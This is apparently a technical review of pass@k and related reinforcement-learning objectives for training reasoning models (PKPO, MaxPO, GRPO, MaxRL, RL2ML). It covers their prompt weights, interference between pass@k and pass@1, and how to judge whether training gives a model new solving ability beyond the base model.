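A wrong rollout gets the average advantage of the sets that could contain it. In the group of eight, half the sets succeed, so m = 0.5. The correct rollout gets +1 and each wrong one gets −0.143. These advantages sum to zero, so the update raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the wrong ones.

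Larger k slowed this training. Chen and colleagues attribute the slowdown to smaller advantages, and a higher learning rate largely removed it. With 32 rollouts and four times the learning rate, the model learned faster at k = 8 than it did at k = 4 with the original rate.

They also tested whether rewarding some wrong answers was enough to produce the gains. When they changed the reward to 1 for 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong rollouts, both pass@1 and pass@k fell, and they fell further at higher percentages. A bonus for varied token choices did not match Pass@k Training either, and the model collapsed at the strongest setting.

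### Advantages that add up to zero

PKPO's baseline leaves a different imbalance because its credits are never negative. Every group with a usable signal therefore makes some answers more likely but doesn't directly make any less likely. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows that this imbalance makes the gradient estimate noisier than necessary, although it remains unbiased.

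Their method, MaxPO, subtracts the average credit of the other rollouts. To avoid the bias described above, it computes each of those credits without comparing against the current rollout. The calculation therefore leaves out two rollouts at a time and requires k to be smaller than N. A rollout's resulting advantage is the average reward of the sets that include it minus the average reward of the sets that don't. These advantages sum to zero across the group.

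The table compares the methods on a group of eight with k = 4. Each cell gives the value for a correct rollout, then for a wrong one. The scales differ between rows, so only values in the same row are comparable.

| Method | One correct of eight | Four correct of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 / −0.38 | 1.00 / −1.00 |
| PKPO before the baseline | 0.500 / 0.214 | 0.500 / 0.486 |
| PKPO as used in training, and RSPO | 0.500 / 0 | 0.057 / 0 |
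| MaxPO | 0.500 / −0.071 | 0.014 / −0.014 |
| Pass@k Training | 1.00 / −0.14 | 0.12 / −0.12 |

When one of eight rollouts is correct, GRPO, MaxPO and Pass@k Training all give each wrong rollout an advantage one-seventh the size of the correct rollout's, with the opposite sign. This ratio is fixed because rewards are 0 or 1 and the advantages add up to zero. The three methods therefore push the model in the same direction for a given group and differ only in how strongly. GRPO pushes hardest when half the rollouts are correct, whereas the other two push much less in that case than after a single success.

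Takashiro and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with MaxPO and PKPO, and estimated the variance of the gradient from the optimiser's running averages. By the end of training, the variance was 77.4% lower with MaxPO. They also measured pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks, using 1,024 samples per problem. MaxPO's average was 2.4% higher than PKPO's with the Llama model and 5.2% higher with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though both methods had trained with k = 2, far below the k = 256 used in the evaluation. GRPO remained competitive at very small k.

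### Two descriptions of one change

PKPO and RSPO start from an objective and derive its gradient, while Pass@k Training adjusts GRPO's advantages. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, prove that the two approaches are equivalent descriptions of a training method. A surrogate reward is a function F(p) that training maximises in place of p. Its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by the slope of F at p, and this slope is the prompt weight. F therefore determines the prompt weight, and the prompt weight determines F up to a constant.

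In GRPO, the simplest case, dividing by the standard deviation weights each problem by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2 arcsin(√p). Ignoring clipping and other corrections, GRPO with very large groups therefore maximises this function rather than p. By the same reasoning, Pass@k Training maximises (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k).

The proof also shows how to build new methods by adding only one scaling factor to existing GRPO software. A developer picks any smooth F, computes its slope at the group's observed success rate, and multiplies GRPO's advantages by the product of that slope and the standard deviation of the rewards.

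Pass@k Training thus optimises a transformed version of pass@k, which gives more relative weight to problems whose correct answers are rare. With k = 8 and very large groups, exact pass@k training weights a problem with p = 0.1% about 7 times as heavily as one with p = 25%. Under the transformed objective, the ratio is about 25. The ratio may differ in small groups, because Pass@k Training matches the transformed objective only as N grows.

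### Results on mathematics and code

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B, an open Google model, and Llama 3.1-8B on the MATH dataset with 16 rollouts per prompt. They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested on held-out problems. In the table, k = 1 is ordinary training and k = 16 is the estimator of Tang and colleagues. The table shows the entropy bonus, which rewards varied token choices, at the best of several strengths.

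| Training | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@4 | Gemma pass@16 | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@4 | Llama pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| k = 2 | 21.5 | 32.9 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| k = 4 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| k = 8 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 56.3 | 61.9 |
| k = 16 | 19.5 | 31.2 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 58.6 |
| Entropy bonus | 20.9 | 32.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 58.2 |

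Raising k from 1 to 8 increased pass@16 by 5.8 points for Gemma and 5.1 for Llama, while pass@1 fell by 1.6 and 2.5 points. The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.9 points, so the gains are clear, but Gemma's drop in pass@1 is only about twice its standard error. Pass@4 was highest after training with k = 4. Training with k = 16 produced a lower pass@16 than k = 8 on both models, although it should have been the best setting for that metric. The paper attributes this to the higher variance of an estimate from a single set.

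The same trade-off appeared in coding. The models were trained on one set of programming problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward, and tested on another set, HumanEval. When k was raised from 1 to 8, Gemma's pass@16 rose from 61.0 to 71.9 and its pass@1 fell from 37.7 to 35.8. Llama's pass@16 rose from 72.8 to 79.3 and its pass@1 fell from 67.4 to 63.6.

The smaller differences in these results may not be reliable. For a fixed model, each further attempt adds no more to pass@k than the one before it. Llama after ordinary training scored 67.38 on HumanEval at pass@1 and 67.45 at pass@2, a gain of 0.07 points, so pass@4 could be at most 67.59. The reported value is 69.22. Noise or some difference in measurement must account for the 1.6 points above that limit, which is as large as many of the gaps between neighbouring values of k.

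### A task on which ordinary training stalls

The trade-off disappeared on harder problems. Walder and Karkhanis trained the same two models on the easy public part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. They used 80% of the puzzles for training and the rest for testing. Training continued until the models had solved no new training puzzles for 1,000 steps. The "found" columns give the percentage of training puzzles that a model solved at least once during training.

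| Training | Gemma found | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@16 | Llama found | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| k = 4 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 38.2 | 87.2 | 24.3 | 42.0 |
| k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 | 88.9 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| k = 16 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 24.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 8.0 | 14.7 |

Ordinary training barely progressed, while PKPO with k = 8 improved pass@1 as well as pass@16. The researchers suggest that judging answers jointly matters more on hard tasks because it encourages exploration.

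The formulas do not fully explain the size of the gap. When a group of 16 contains exactly one success, training with k = 8 and training with k = 16 both credit the correct rollout and ignore the wrong ones, differing only by a constant factor of two. When a group contains no success, the model learns nothing from it under either setting. Any systematic difference must therefore come mainly from groups with two or more successes, where k = 16 gives no credit but k = 8 still credits correct rollouts in groups with up to nine successes. If the other settings were equal, the result suggests that training must keep reinforcing correct answers to a problem beyond the first success, while successes are still uncommon.

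### Results on logic puzzles

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. The table's other two rows cover a larger model on the same puzzles and a ByteDance model on problems with images. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@k.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Pass@1 training | Pass@k Training |
|---|---|---|---|
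| Qwen2.5-7B, Enigmata | 4.8 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.4 / 4.8 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KORBench | 36.5 / 45.9 | 37.7 / 45.6 | 47.7 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 4.2 / 15.8 | 5.4 / 19.1 | 7.1 / 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Enigmata | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, image problems | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 |

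The 7-billion-parameter model gained most from Pass@k Training, including on KORBench, a reasoning benchmark outside its training data. Its pass@1 also rose. On Enigmata, the largest improvements came in two categories where the model was weak after ordinary training. Pass@1 on arithmetic puzzles was 27.4% after Pass@k Training, compared with 6.6% after ordinary training. On cryptographic puzzles, it was 14.0% compared with 1.2%.

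The 32-billion-parameter model did not get stuck in this way. Ordinary training raised its pass@1 on cryptographic puzzles from 1.5% to 95.8%. On Enigmata as a whole, Pass@k Training scored only 1.4 points higher than ordinary training on pass@k and 0.7 points lower on pass@1, a smaller version of the trade-off in the MATH results.

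## Giving hard problems more weight, and what it costs in single-answer accuracy

Training on pass@k raised pass@1 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered it on MATH. One objective can do both because it changes how the update divides among prompts. On average, ordinary training, GRPO and pass@k training differ only in the prompt weight, w(p), by which they multiply each prompt's gradient of p. The expected update is the average over all training prompts of

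w(p) × gradient of p

### Prompt weights compared

Ordinary training maximises the expected reward, p, and gives every prompt a weight of 1. Maximum likelihood, the standard objective of supervised learning, maximises log p instead, which weights each prompt by 1/p. The MaxRL method approximates maximum likelihood with N rollouts per prompt.

| Objective | w(p) | p = 90% | p = 50% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
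|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| pass@8 | 8(1 − p)^7 | 0.0000008 | 0.06 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| MaxRL, N = 16 | (1 − (1 − p)^16)/p | 1.1 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| MaxRL, N = 512 | (1 − (1 − p)^512)/p | 1.1 | 2 | 99 | 401 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 1.1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate can absorb a constant factor. Pass@8 training weights a problem with p = 0.1% about 127 times as heavily as one with p = 50%, mostly because it gives the easier problem almost no weight. It weights problems with p = 0.1% and p = 1% almost equally. MaxRL with 512 rollouts weights the 0.1% problem four times as heavily as the 1% problem, and it never gives an easy problem a weight below 1.

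These weights overstate the influence of hard problems, because the gradient of p is small when successes are rare. It equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average direction of correct rollouts and that of wrong ones, so the strength of a prompt's pull on the model is w(p) times p(1 − p). At p = 0.1%, the pull is 0.001 for expected reward, 0.008 for pass@8, 0.03 for GRPO, 0.40 for MaxRL with 512 rollouts and 0.999 for maximum likelihood. A problem the model solves half the time pulls 250 times as hard as one at p = 0.1% under expected reward, but half as hard under maximum likelihood.

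### Maximum likelihood as a sum of pass@k objectives

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the company Impossible introduced MaxRL in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026). They observe that a model given a checkable task has some probability p of answering correctly, just as an image classifier has some probability of choosing the right label. Supervised training would maximise the logarithm of p. A reasoning model cannot be trained this way directly, because it reaches its answer through randomly sampled steps, so p can only be estimated from samples.

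The logarithm has a standard expansion:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k rollouts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. The gradient of log p is therefore

gradient of pass@1 + ½ gradient of pass@2 + ⅓ gradient of pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The k-th term gives a prompt a weight of (1 − p)^(k−1), because the factor 1/k cancels the k in the pass@k weight. The later terms therefore matter mainly for hard problems, where p is small. At p = 50%, the first four terms add up to 1.875, close to the full weight of 2. At p = 0.1%, they add up to just under 4, while the full weight is 1,000.

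MaxRL estimates this gradient by averaging over only the correct rollouts. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, adds up the directions of the correct rollouts and divides by N. MaxRL divides by the number of correct rollouts instead, and makes no update if there are none.

This small change makes N rollouts correspond to exactly the first N terms of the sum. If a group contains a success, its correct rollouts are a random sample of the model's correct answers, and their average direction is on average the gradient of log p. The chance that the group contains a success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update is therefore

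(1 − (1 − p)^N) × gradient of log p = [(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p] × gradient of p

The factor in square brackets is the sum of the first N prompt weights. It also equals the discovery probability divided by p, so MaxRL reduces the weight on a hard problem only to the extent that the group fails to find a correct answer.

Under MaxRL, sampling more rollouts per prompt changes the objective, whereas under REINFORCE it only gives a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. Going from 16 to 512 rollouts under MaxRL raises the weight of a problem with pass rate p = 0.1% from 16 to 401, while the weight of a problem solved half the time stays at 2. GRPO's average weight on hard problems also grows with the number of rollouts, but at p = 0.1% it levels off at 32, far below 1/p = 1,000.

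### A one-line change to GRPO

In practice, MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward to reduce noise and then divides by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If K of the N rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of N/K − 1 and each wrong one has −1. With one success in eight, the advantages are +7 and −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. That group's contribution to the gradient has the same direction under both methods, but is 2.65 times as large under MaxRL. With four successes in eight, the two methods give identical advantages.

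A lone success also keeps its influence in a large group, unlike under GRPO. Its weight in the prompt's update is (N − 1)/N, which is 0.94 with 16 rollouts and 0.998 with 512.

The practical version skips the update for groups without a success, even though subtracting the mean would call for one, because the researchers found that this worked better. Skipping the update removes one term from the sum, so a group of 16 optimises the first 15 terms. The method requires rewards of 0 or 1, and the researchers tested it only with fresh rollouts from the current model for each update.

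### From image labels to mathematics

The first experiment compared MaxRL with exact maximum likelihood training on image classification, where exact training is possible because a classifier computes the probability of every label. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, and gave a reward of 1 for choosing the right label. MaxRL came close to exact training once it had enough rollouts. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low starting success rate, even with many rollouts per image.

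For the second experiment, they generated a million mazes and trained a model with about three million parameters for 9,000 steps, using 4 to 128 rollouts per maze. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which measures each rollout against the average of the others and gives every prompt a weight of 1. At every k they tested, MaxRL with 4 rollouts did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

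With four rollouts, the practical version's prompt weight ranges only from 1 to 3. This mild preference for hard mazes was enough to outperform RLOO with 32 times as many rollouts, so the result does not depend on the extreme weights that very large groups produce.

The third experiment trained a 360-million-parameter language model for up to 50 epochs on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, while their pass@k fell far below the base model's. MaxRL learned more slowly at first, but it overtook them after about 30 epochs and ended with a higher pass@1. Its pass@k stayed above the base model's for much of the training.

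The researchers trained their largest models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. They tested both on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. MaxRL also improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

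The paper's claimed gain of up to 20 times applies to test-time sampling, not training. When a program can check every answer, a model with higher pass@k needs fewer samples to find a correct one. The reported gains over GRPO range from 2.3 to 19.2 times.

Such ratios can be large even when the difference in pass@k is small. Suppose a GRPO model solves 60% of problems within 64 samples and 62% within 1,024. A model that solves 62% within 64 samples is two points better at that budget, but it reaches 62% with one-sixteenth as many samples. The ratio also doesn't measure how well a model does when no program can check its answers, where pass@1 matters more.

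During training, MaxRL produced at least one correct rollout for a larger share of prompts than GRPO did, and the gap persisted. GRPO and RLOO pushed individual prompts' success rates towards 0 or 1, the same uneven learning seen in the IsoCompute experiments with small groups, while MaxRL kept a broad spread of success rates. The researchers conjecture that GRPO's extra weight on nearly solved problems contributes to its loss of pass@k when a dataset contains many easy problems.

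### Weights beyond maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is a natural reference point, but it may not be the best objective for a training run of limited length. *RL2ML* (Zheng, May 2026) replaces the weight 1/p with p^(−γ), where γ is adjustable. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and values above 1 favour hard problems even more.

As in MaxRL, the trainer can only estimate a truncated version of this objective from N rollouts, and Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for it. The truncated objective is again a weighted sum of pass@1 to pass@N. MaxRL weights pass@k by 1/k, whereas γ = 2 weights them all equally.

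Zheng also calculates how much weight each choice gives to the successes in a given group. The table gives this weight for a group of 16, as the factor that multiplies the average direction of the successful rollouts.

| γ | One of 16 correct | Eight of 16 correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected reward) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 (MaxRL) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 1 |

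A group with few successes has less influence than one with many when γ is below 1, and more when γ is above 1. A single lucky answer can then dominate the update and make it noisier. For a group with one success, raising γ from 1 to 2 multiplies the variance of the update by about 72.

A larger γ also produces larger updates, so a comparison at a single learning rate can mistake bigger steps for a better objective. Zheng therefore compares the objectives at equal update length. The immediate gain in an evaluation metric is then proportional to

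Σ v′(p) w(p) ℓ / √(Σ w(p)² ℓ)

The sums run over the prompts. v′(p) is the rate at which the metric rises with p, and ℓ is the squared length of the prompt's gradient, which measures how easily training changes the prompt's success probability. Extra weight on a hard prompt is useful only if raising its success probability improves the metric and training can raise that probability.

Under the formula, the best weights are proportional to v′(p). For pass@1, v′(p) is 1 for every prompt, so the best choice for a single step is γ = 0. If MaxRL improves pass@1 more than ordinary training does, the benefit must build up over many steps, perhaps because problems that become solvable early provide more successes later. The formula covers only one step, so it cannot capture this effect. It also assumes that training on one prompt does not affect the others. Zheng illustrates the choice of γ with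 stylised curves and does not train models with different values.

### How pass@k training can lower pass@1

Language models do not satisfy that assumption, because all prompts share the same parameters. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) use this in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* to explain why pass@k training can reduce pass@1. Because prompt weights are never negative, improving pass@k on a single prompt does not lower pass@1 on that prompt. The two objectives can conflict only when the trainer averages over prompts.

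Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter and there are ten problems, nine with p = 50% and a tenth with p = 1%. Moving the parameter one step right raises p by one percentage point on each of the nine and lowers it by one percentage point on the tenth. Moving it one step left does the reverse, so the tenth problem interferes negatively with the other nine.

The direction of training depends on whether the nine problems together outweigh the tenth.

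| Objective | Total weight of the nine | Weight of the tenth | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 9 | 1 | Right |
| GRPO, very large groups | 18 | 10 | Right |
| MaxRL, N = 16 | 18 | 15 | Right |
| pass@8 | 0.56 | 7.5 | Left |
| MaxRL, N = 512 | 18 | 99 | Left |

A step to the left lowers average pass@1 by 0.8 points, because nine problems each lose a point and the tenth gains one. It raises average pass@8 by about 0.66 points, because the tenth problem's pass@8 rises from 7.7% to 14.9% while the others lose less than 0.1 points each. Pass@8 training therefore favors this step, even though it lowers average pass@1.

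The general proof assigns each prompt an agreement score, a, which is the inner product of its own gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. The score is positive if training on that prompt also helps average pass@1, and negative if it hurts. Barakat and colleagues show that

(average pass@k gradient) · (average pass@1 gradient) = average of w(p) × a

When the result is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. With equal weights, the average score a is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, which cannot be negative. Unequal weights can make the average negative if the heavily weighted prompts have negative scores. In the example, the score is 0.8 for each of the nine problems and −0.8 for the tenth. The plain average is 0.64, and the average with pass@8 weights is −0.55.

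A larger k shifts more of the weight to hard prompts. If the interfering prompts are all harder than the rest, the pass@k and pass@1 gradients provably conflict once k exceeds a threshold. In the ten-problem example, the conflict begins at k = 5. Interfering prompts need not be the hardest ones, however. If no prompt has a negative score, pass@k training cannot conflict with pass@1 at any k, which is consistent with results such as those on ARC-AGI-1, where both measures rose.

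The earlier example of a model that cannot tell three problems apart is another case of negative interference, because shifting probability to method B helps the model on one problem and hurts it on the other two.

Interference can also harm hard problems. Under expected reward, training on the ten problems pushes the success rate on the tenth towards zero. *POPE* (2026) tested pass@k training on the reasoning that a larger k might stop the model from perfecting some problems at the expense of others. Giving hard problems more weight can therefore protect them or make the model worse at easier ones.

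### Measuring the conflict in real models

Barakat and colleagues first measured gradients without training anything. They used two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, with eight and seven billion parameters, and sampled 2,000 problems from MATH. To save computation, they calculated gradients only for the last hidden layer.

The comparison for the larger model used 86 problems with success rates below 10% and 464 with rates above 85%. The hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores, and the easy ones mostly had positive scores. The average score was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. For the smaller model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones under pass@k weights, and the average fell from +0.030 to −0.27.

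These measurements support the mechanism, but the selection of problems makes a conflict easier to find. The larger model's comparison omits about 1,450 of the 2,000 problems, including all those of medium difficulty. Such problems still have some pass@k weight, and their agreement scores could change the sign of the average.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps. They did this five times, with a different random sample of 2,000 problems each time, and tested on the 500 problems of MATH-500 with 32 answers per problem. The last column shows the cosine of the angle between the two average gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

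| Step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.07% | 83.80% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.79% | 84.48% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.19% | 85.01% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.46% | 85.03% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.67% | 85.45% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40 points, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.49. The trade-off worsened during training. In the first 250 steps, pass@8 rose by 1.21 points and pass@1 fell by 0.88. In the next 250, pass@8 rose by only 0.44 points and pass@1 fell by another 1.52.

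The experiment is small, testing only k = 8 on one model. It used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, here with about 2.6 million parameters. The published comparison is with the model before training. A matching run trained on pass@1 would show how much of the decline comes from the objective rather than the rest of the recipe. The objective is a plausible cause, because the two gradients began to conflict, as measured by their cosine, as pass@1 started to fall.

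PKPO models trained with a larger k have lower pass@1, but this is weaker evidence of interference than the Qwen run, where pass@1 fell below its starting level. Pass@k training gives half-solved problems so little weight that they improve more slowly, which could explain the lower pass@1 without any interference. Slower improvement does not so easily explain a fall below the starting level.

Barakat and colleagues suggest that trainers who want to improve both pass@1 and pass@k check whether low-success prompts have negative agreement scores before raising k. They also suggest capping the prompt weights or combining the two objectives.

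### The case for using pass@k only as a diagnostic

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, had already argued that pass@k is useful for evaluation but unsuitable for training. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k shows that a model can find answers it does not reliably give. But Yu argues that pass@k loses its signal on very easy and very hard problems when used as a training objective.

The prompt weight approaches k on the hardest problems, but the trainer can apply it only to successes it has sampled, and small groups of rollouts rarely contain any. On the easiest problems, the weight approaches zero. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that in estimators that count sets of rollouts, it becomes exactly zero once fewer than k − 1 rollouts are wrong, because every set of k then contains at least two successes, so removing any one of them would not make the set fail. Training on pass@8 therefore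 provides almost no signal for improving a model's success rate on a problem from 90% to 99%.

The objection about easy problems is correct and applies only to pass@k. Expected reward keeps a weight of 1 at every success rate, and MaxRL's weight never falls below 1. The objection about hard problems applies to every method that learns only from sampled successes, including ordinary training. It limits what pass@k can achieve, but it is no reason to prefer pass@1, because pass@8 gives a rare success more weight when one appears.

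Yu also argues that pass@k offers no new direction for training, because its gradient is a multiple of the pass@1 gradient. The proof covers only a single prompt, but the paper extends the conclusion to the average over prompts. Barakat and colleagues show that this extension fails, because the average pass@k and pass@1 gradients can point in different directions and even conflict. The ARC-AGI-1 runs also suggest that changing the prompt weights can help a model learn where ordinary training stalls.

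Another argument is that training can reduce the variety of correct answers. Yu considers two families of correct answers, one that the model already finds and one too rare to appear in most groups. If training never samples the second family, each update strengthens the first. As p approaches 1, the difference between pass@k and pass@1 disappears, and the extra samples help little.

This describes a real danger for rare solutions, but the proof does not show that pass@k training in particular causes it, because the proof's update raises the probability of successful answers without applying the pass@k weight. With that weight, an update on a problem with p = 90% is over a million times weaker than under expected reward. Pass@k training therefore slows the concentration that the argument describes, but it does not help find the second family.

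Yu recommends rewarding exploration directly and using pass@k only for measurement. The argument is theoretical and includes no training runs, so it leaves open how much changing prompt weights can achieve in the wide range between problems the model never solves and those it almost always solves.

### Lowering k during training

If a large k helps early and hurts later, a trainer can lower k during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and with k = 1 after that. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k at every larger k they tested.

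At the switch, the weight of a problem the model solves half the time jumps from 0.06 to 1, while that of a problem with p = 1% drops from 7.5 to 1. The model first learns to solve more problems at least occasionally, then learns to solve them more reliably. The switch also answers Yu's objection about easy problems, because they have the same weight as hard ones once k is 1.

Annealing shows that pass@1 lost during pass@k training can be recovered, but it does not remove the interference between prompts. The second phase is ordinary training, which reduced pass@k on GSM8K when continued for many passes through the data, so a long enough second phase might undo the gains of the first. The published example uses only one schedule, so it does not show how the best switching point depends on the model or the problems, or how long the higher pass@k lasts.

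Chen and colleagues, who developed Pass@k Training, likewise treat pass@1 as the more important measure in practice, and they report that their method's benefits can carry over to it. On the logic puzzles, this happened for their smaller model but not for the larger one, which fits the view that any loss in pass@1 from using pass@k depends on the model and the prompts.

### Does MaxRL avoid the trade-off?

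*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* claims that a single objective can improve both measures without a schedule. Its results are good evidence that emphasising hard problems need not reduce pass@1. The final Qwen3 models matched or exceeded GRPO on pass@1, and the GSM8K model ended above both alternatives. MaxRL also avoids pass@k's weakness on easy problems because it continues to reward higher reliability.

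But the proof about interference applies to any set of prompt weights, including MaxRL's. In the ten-problem example, MaxRL improves pass@1 with 16 rollouts but lowers it with 512, because the larger group raises the tenth problem's weight from 15 to 99. The example is artificial, and real prompts may interfere much less. Still, it shows that the extra weight larger groups give to hard problems, which makes them attractive under MaxRL, could also lower pass@1.

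The Qwen3 experiments used 16 rollouts per prompt, where the weight cannot exceed 15. The maze and GSM8K experiments used much smaller models, with up to 128 rollouts for the mazes and 128 for GSM8K. None of these runs trained a reasoning model of more than a billion parameters with 512 rollouts, which would give a problem with p = 0.1% a weight of 401. A direct test would train such a model with MaxRL at N = 16 and N = 512 and measure the angle between its average gradient and the pass@1 gradient during training.

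## How to tell a new solution from one the base model already had

A language model gives every token some probability at each step, so every possible answer has some probability too, including correct solutions to problems far too hard for the model. Yue and colleagues note that, with enough attempts, even drawing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary would produce correct reasoning. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, random drawing would produce a particular 1,000-token answer about once in 10⁵¹⁰⁷ attempts. Many evaluators use top-p sampling, which removes the least likely tokens at each step and so makes some answers impossible, but a different setting would make them possible again.

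The claim that training took a model "beyond the base model" can be tested only if it specifies a number of samples. One workable definition is that a model can solve a problem with k samples if its pass@k on that problem is at least 95%, which requires a per-sample success probability p of about 3/k. Suppose training raises p from 0.1% to 10%. At 64 samples, the trained model solves the problem 99.9% of the time and the base model 6% of the time, so the problem is newly solvable. At 4,096 samples, the base model solves it 98% of the time, so the problem was already solvable and training only made success more likely.

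Evaluators still need a sampling budget even if they compute the probability that the base model assigns to a trained model's answer. Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts each token of a text on average. A perplexity of 1.2 means a typical token probability of 83%, but a specific 1,000-token answer with that perplexity has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Low perplexity means that the answer resembles the base model's own writing. The success probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all correct answers, and evaluators can estimate it only by sampling.

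### What zero successes prove

If the base model fails a problem in all n samples, p is probably small, but it need not be zero. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the chance of n failures, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,024 failures, the bound is 0.29%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, another common choice, gives 0.36%. The last column of the table shows how often a training group of 512 rollouts would contain a success if p equaled the bound.

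| Failures without a success | Upper bound on p | Chance of a success in 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 99.75% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14% |

A large group in one training step may therefore still contain a solution to a problem that the base model failed 1,024 times. The bound is also wrong for some problems on a long list. Of 100 problems with p = 0.29%, about five would produce no success in 1,024 samples.

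### Matching the budget

Training can sample a problem more times than the evaluation does. A run with N = 512 that visits a problem three times draws 1,536 rollouts for it. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of being correct until the first success, the run has a 78% chance of finding a correct answer, which it can then reinforce until the model solves the problem routinely. A base model tested with 256 samples has only a 23% chance of finding one. Comparing the two would make the ability look new, even though the base model might have found the same answer with 1,536 attempts.

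On training problems, the base model should therefore get at least as many samples as training drew for each problem. Yue and colleagues roughly matched the two numbers in their controlled experiments. They trained on 2,000 problems for 450 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or about 230 rollouts per problem, and compared the models at 256 samples. A run with groups of 512 would require thousands of base model samples per problem. Even then the match is imperfect, because the model changes between visits to a problem, and what it learns from other problems may raise or lower p.

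Held-out problems give a cleaner test. Training never sampled them, so it cannot have found their answers by chance, and it is fair to compare the base and trained models using the same number of samples. Any gain must come from something the model learned on other problems. Yue and colleagues held out 821 problems from the same collection for this purpose. Held-out problems may still have been in the base model's original training text, and it could then recall an answer instead of working it out, so problems from recent competitions are safer than older ones.

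Two models can use very different numbers of tokens to produce the same number of samples. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248. The base model could therefore write about 512 answers with the tokens the trained model uses for 256. Evaluators should match samples to learn which problems a model can solve in a given number of attempts, and match tokens to learn whether a user would do better by sampling the base model more.

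### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1,024 of 64%. With many samples per problem, lucky guesses therefore raise pass@k as well as rare solutions. They may raise the base model's score more, because it solves fewer problems by reasoning.

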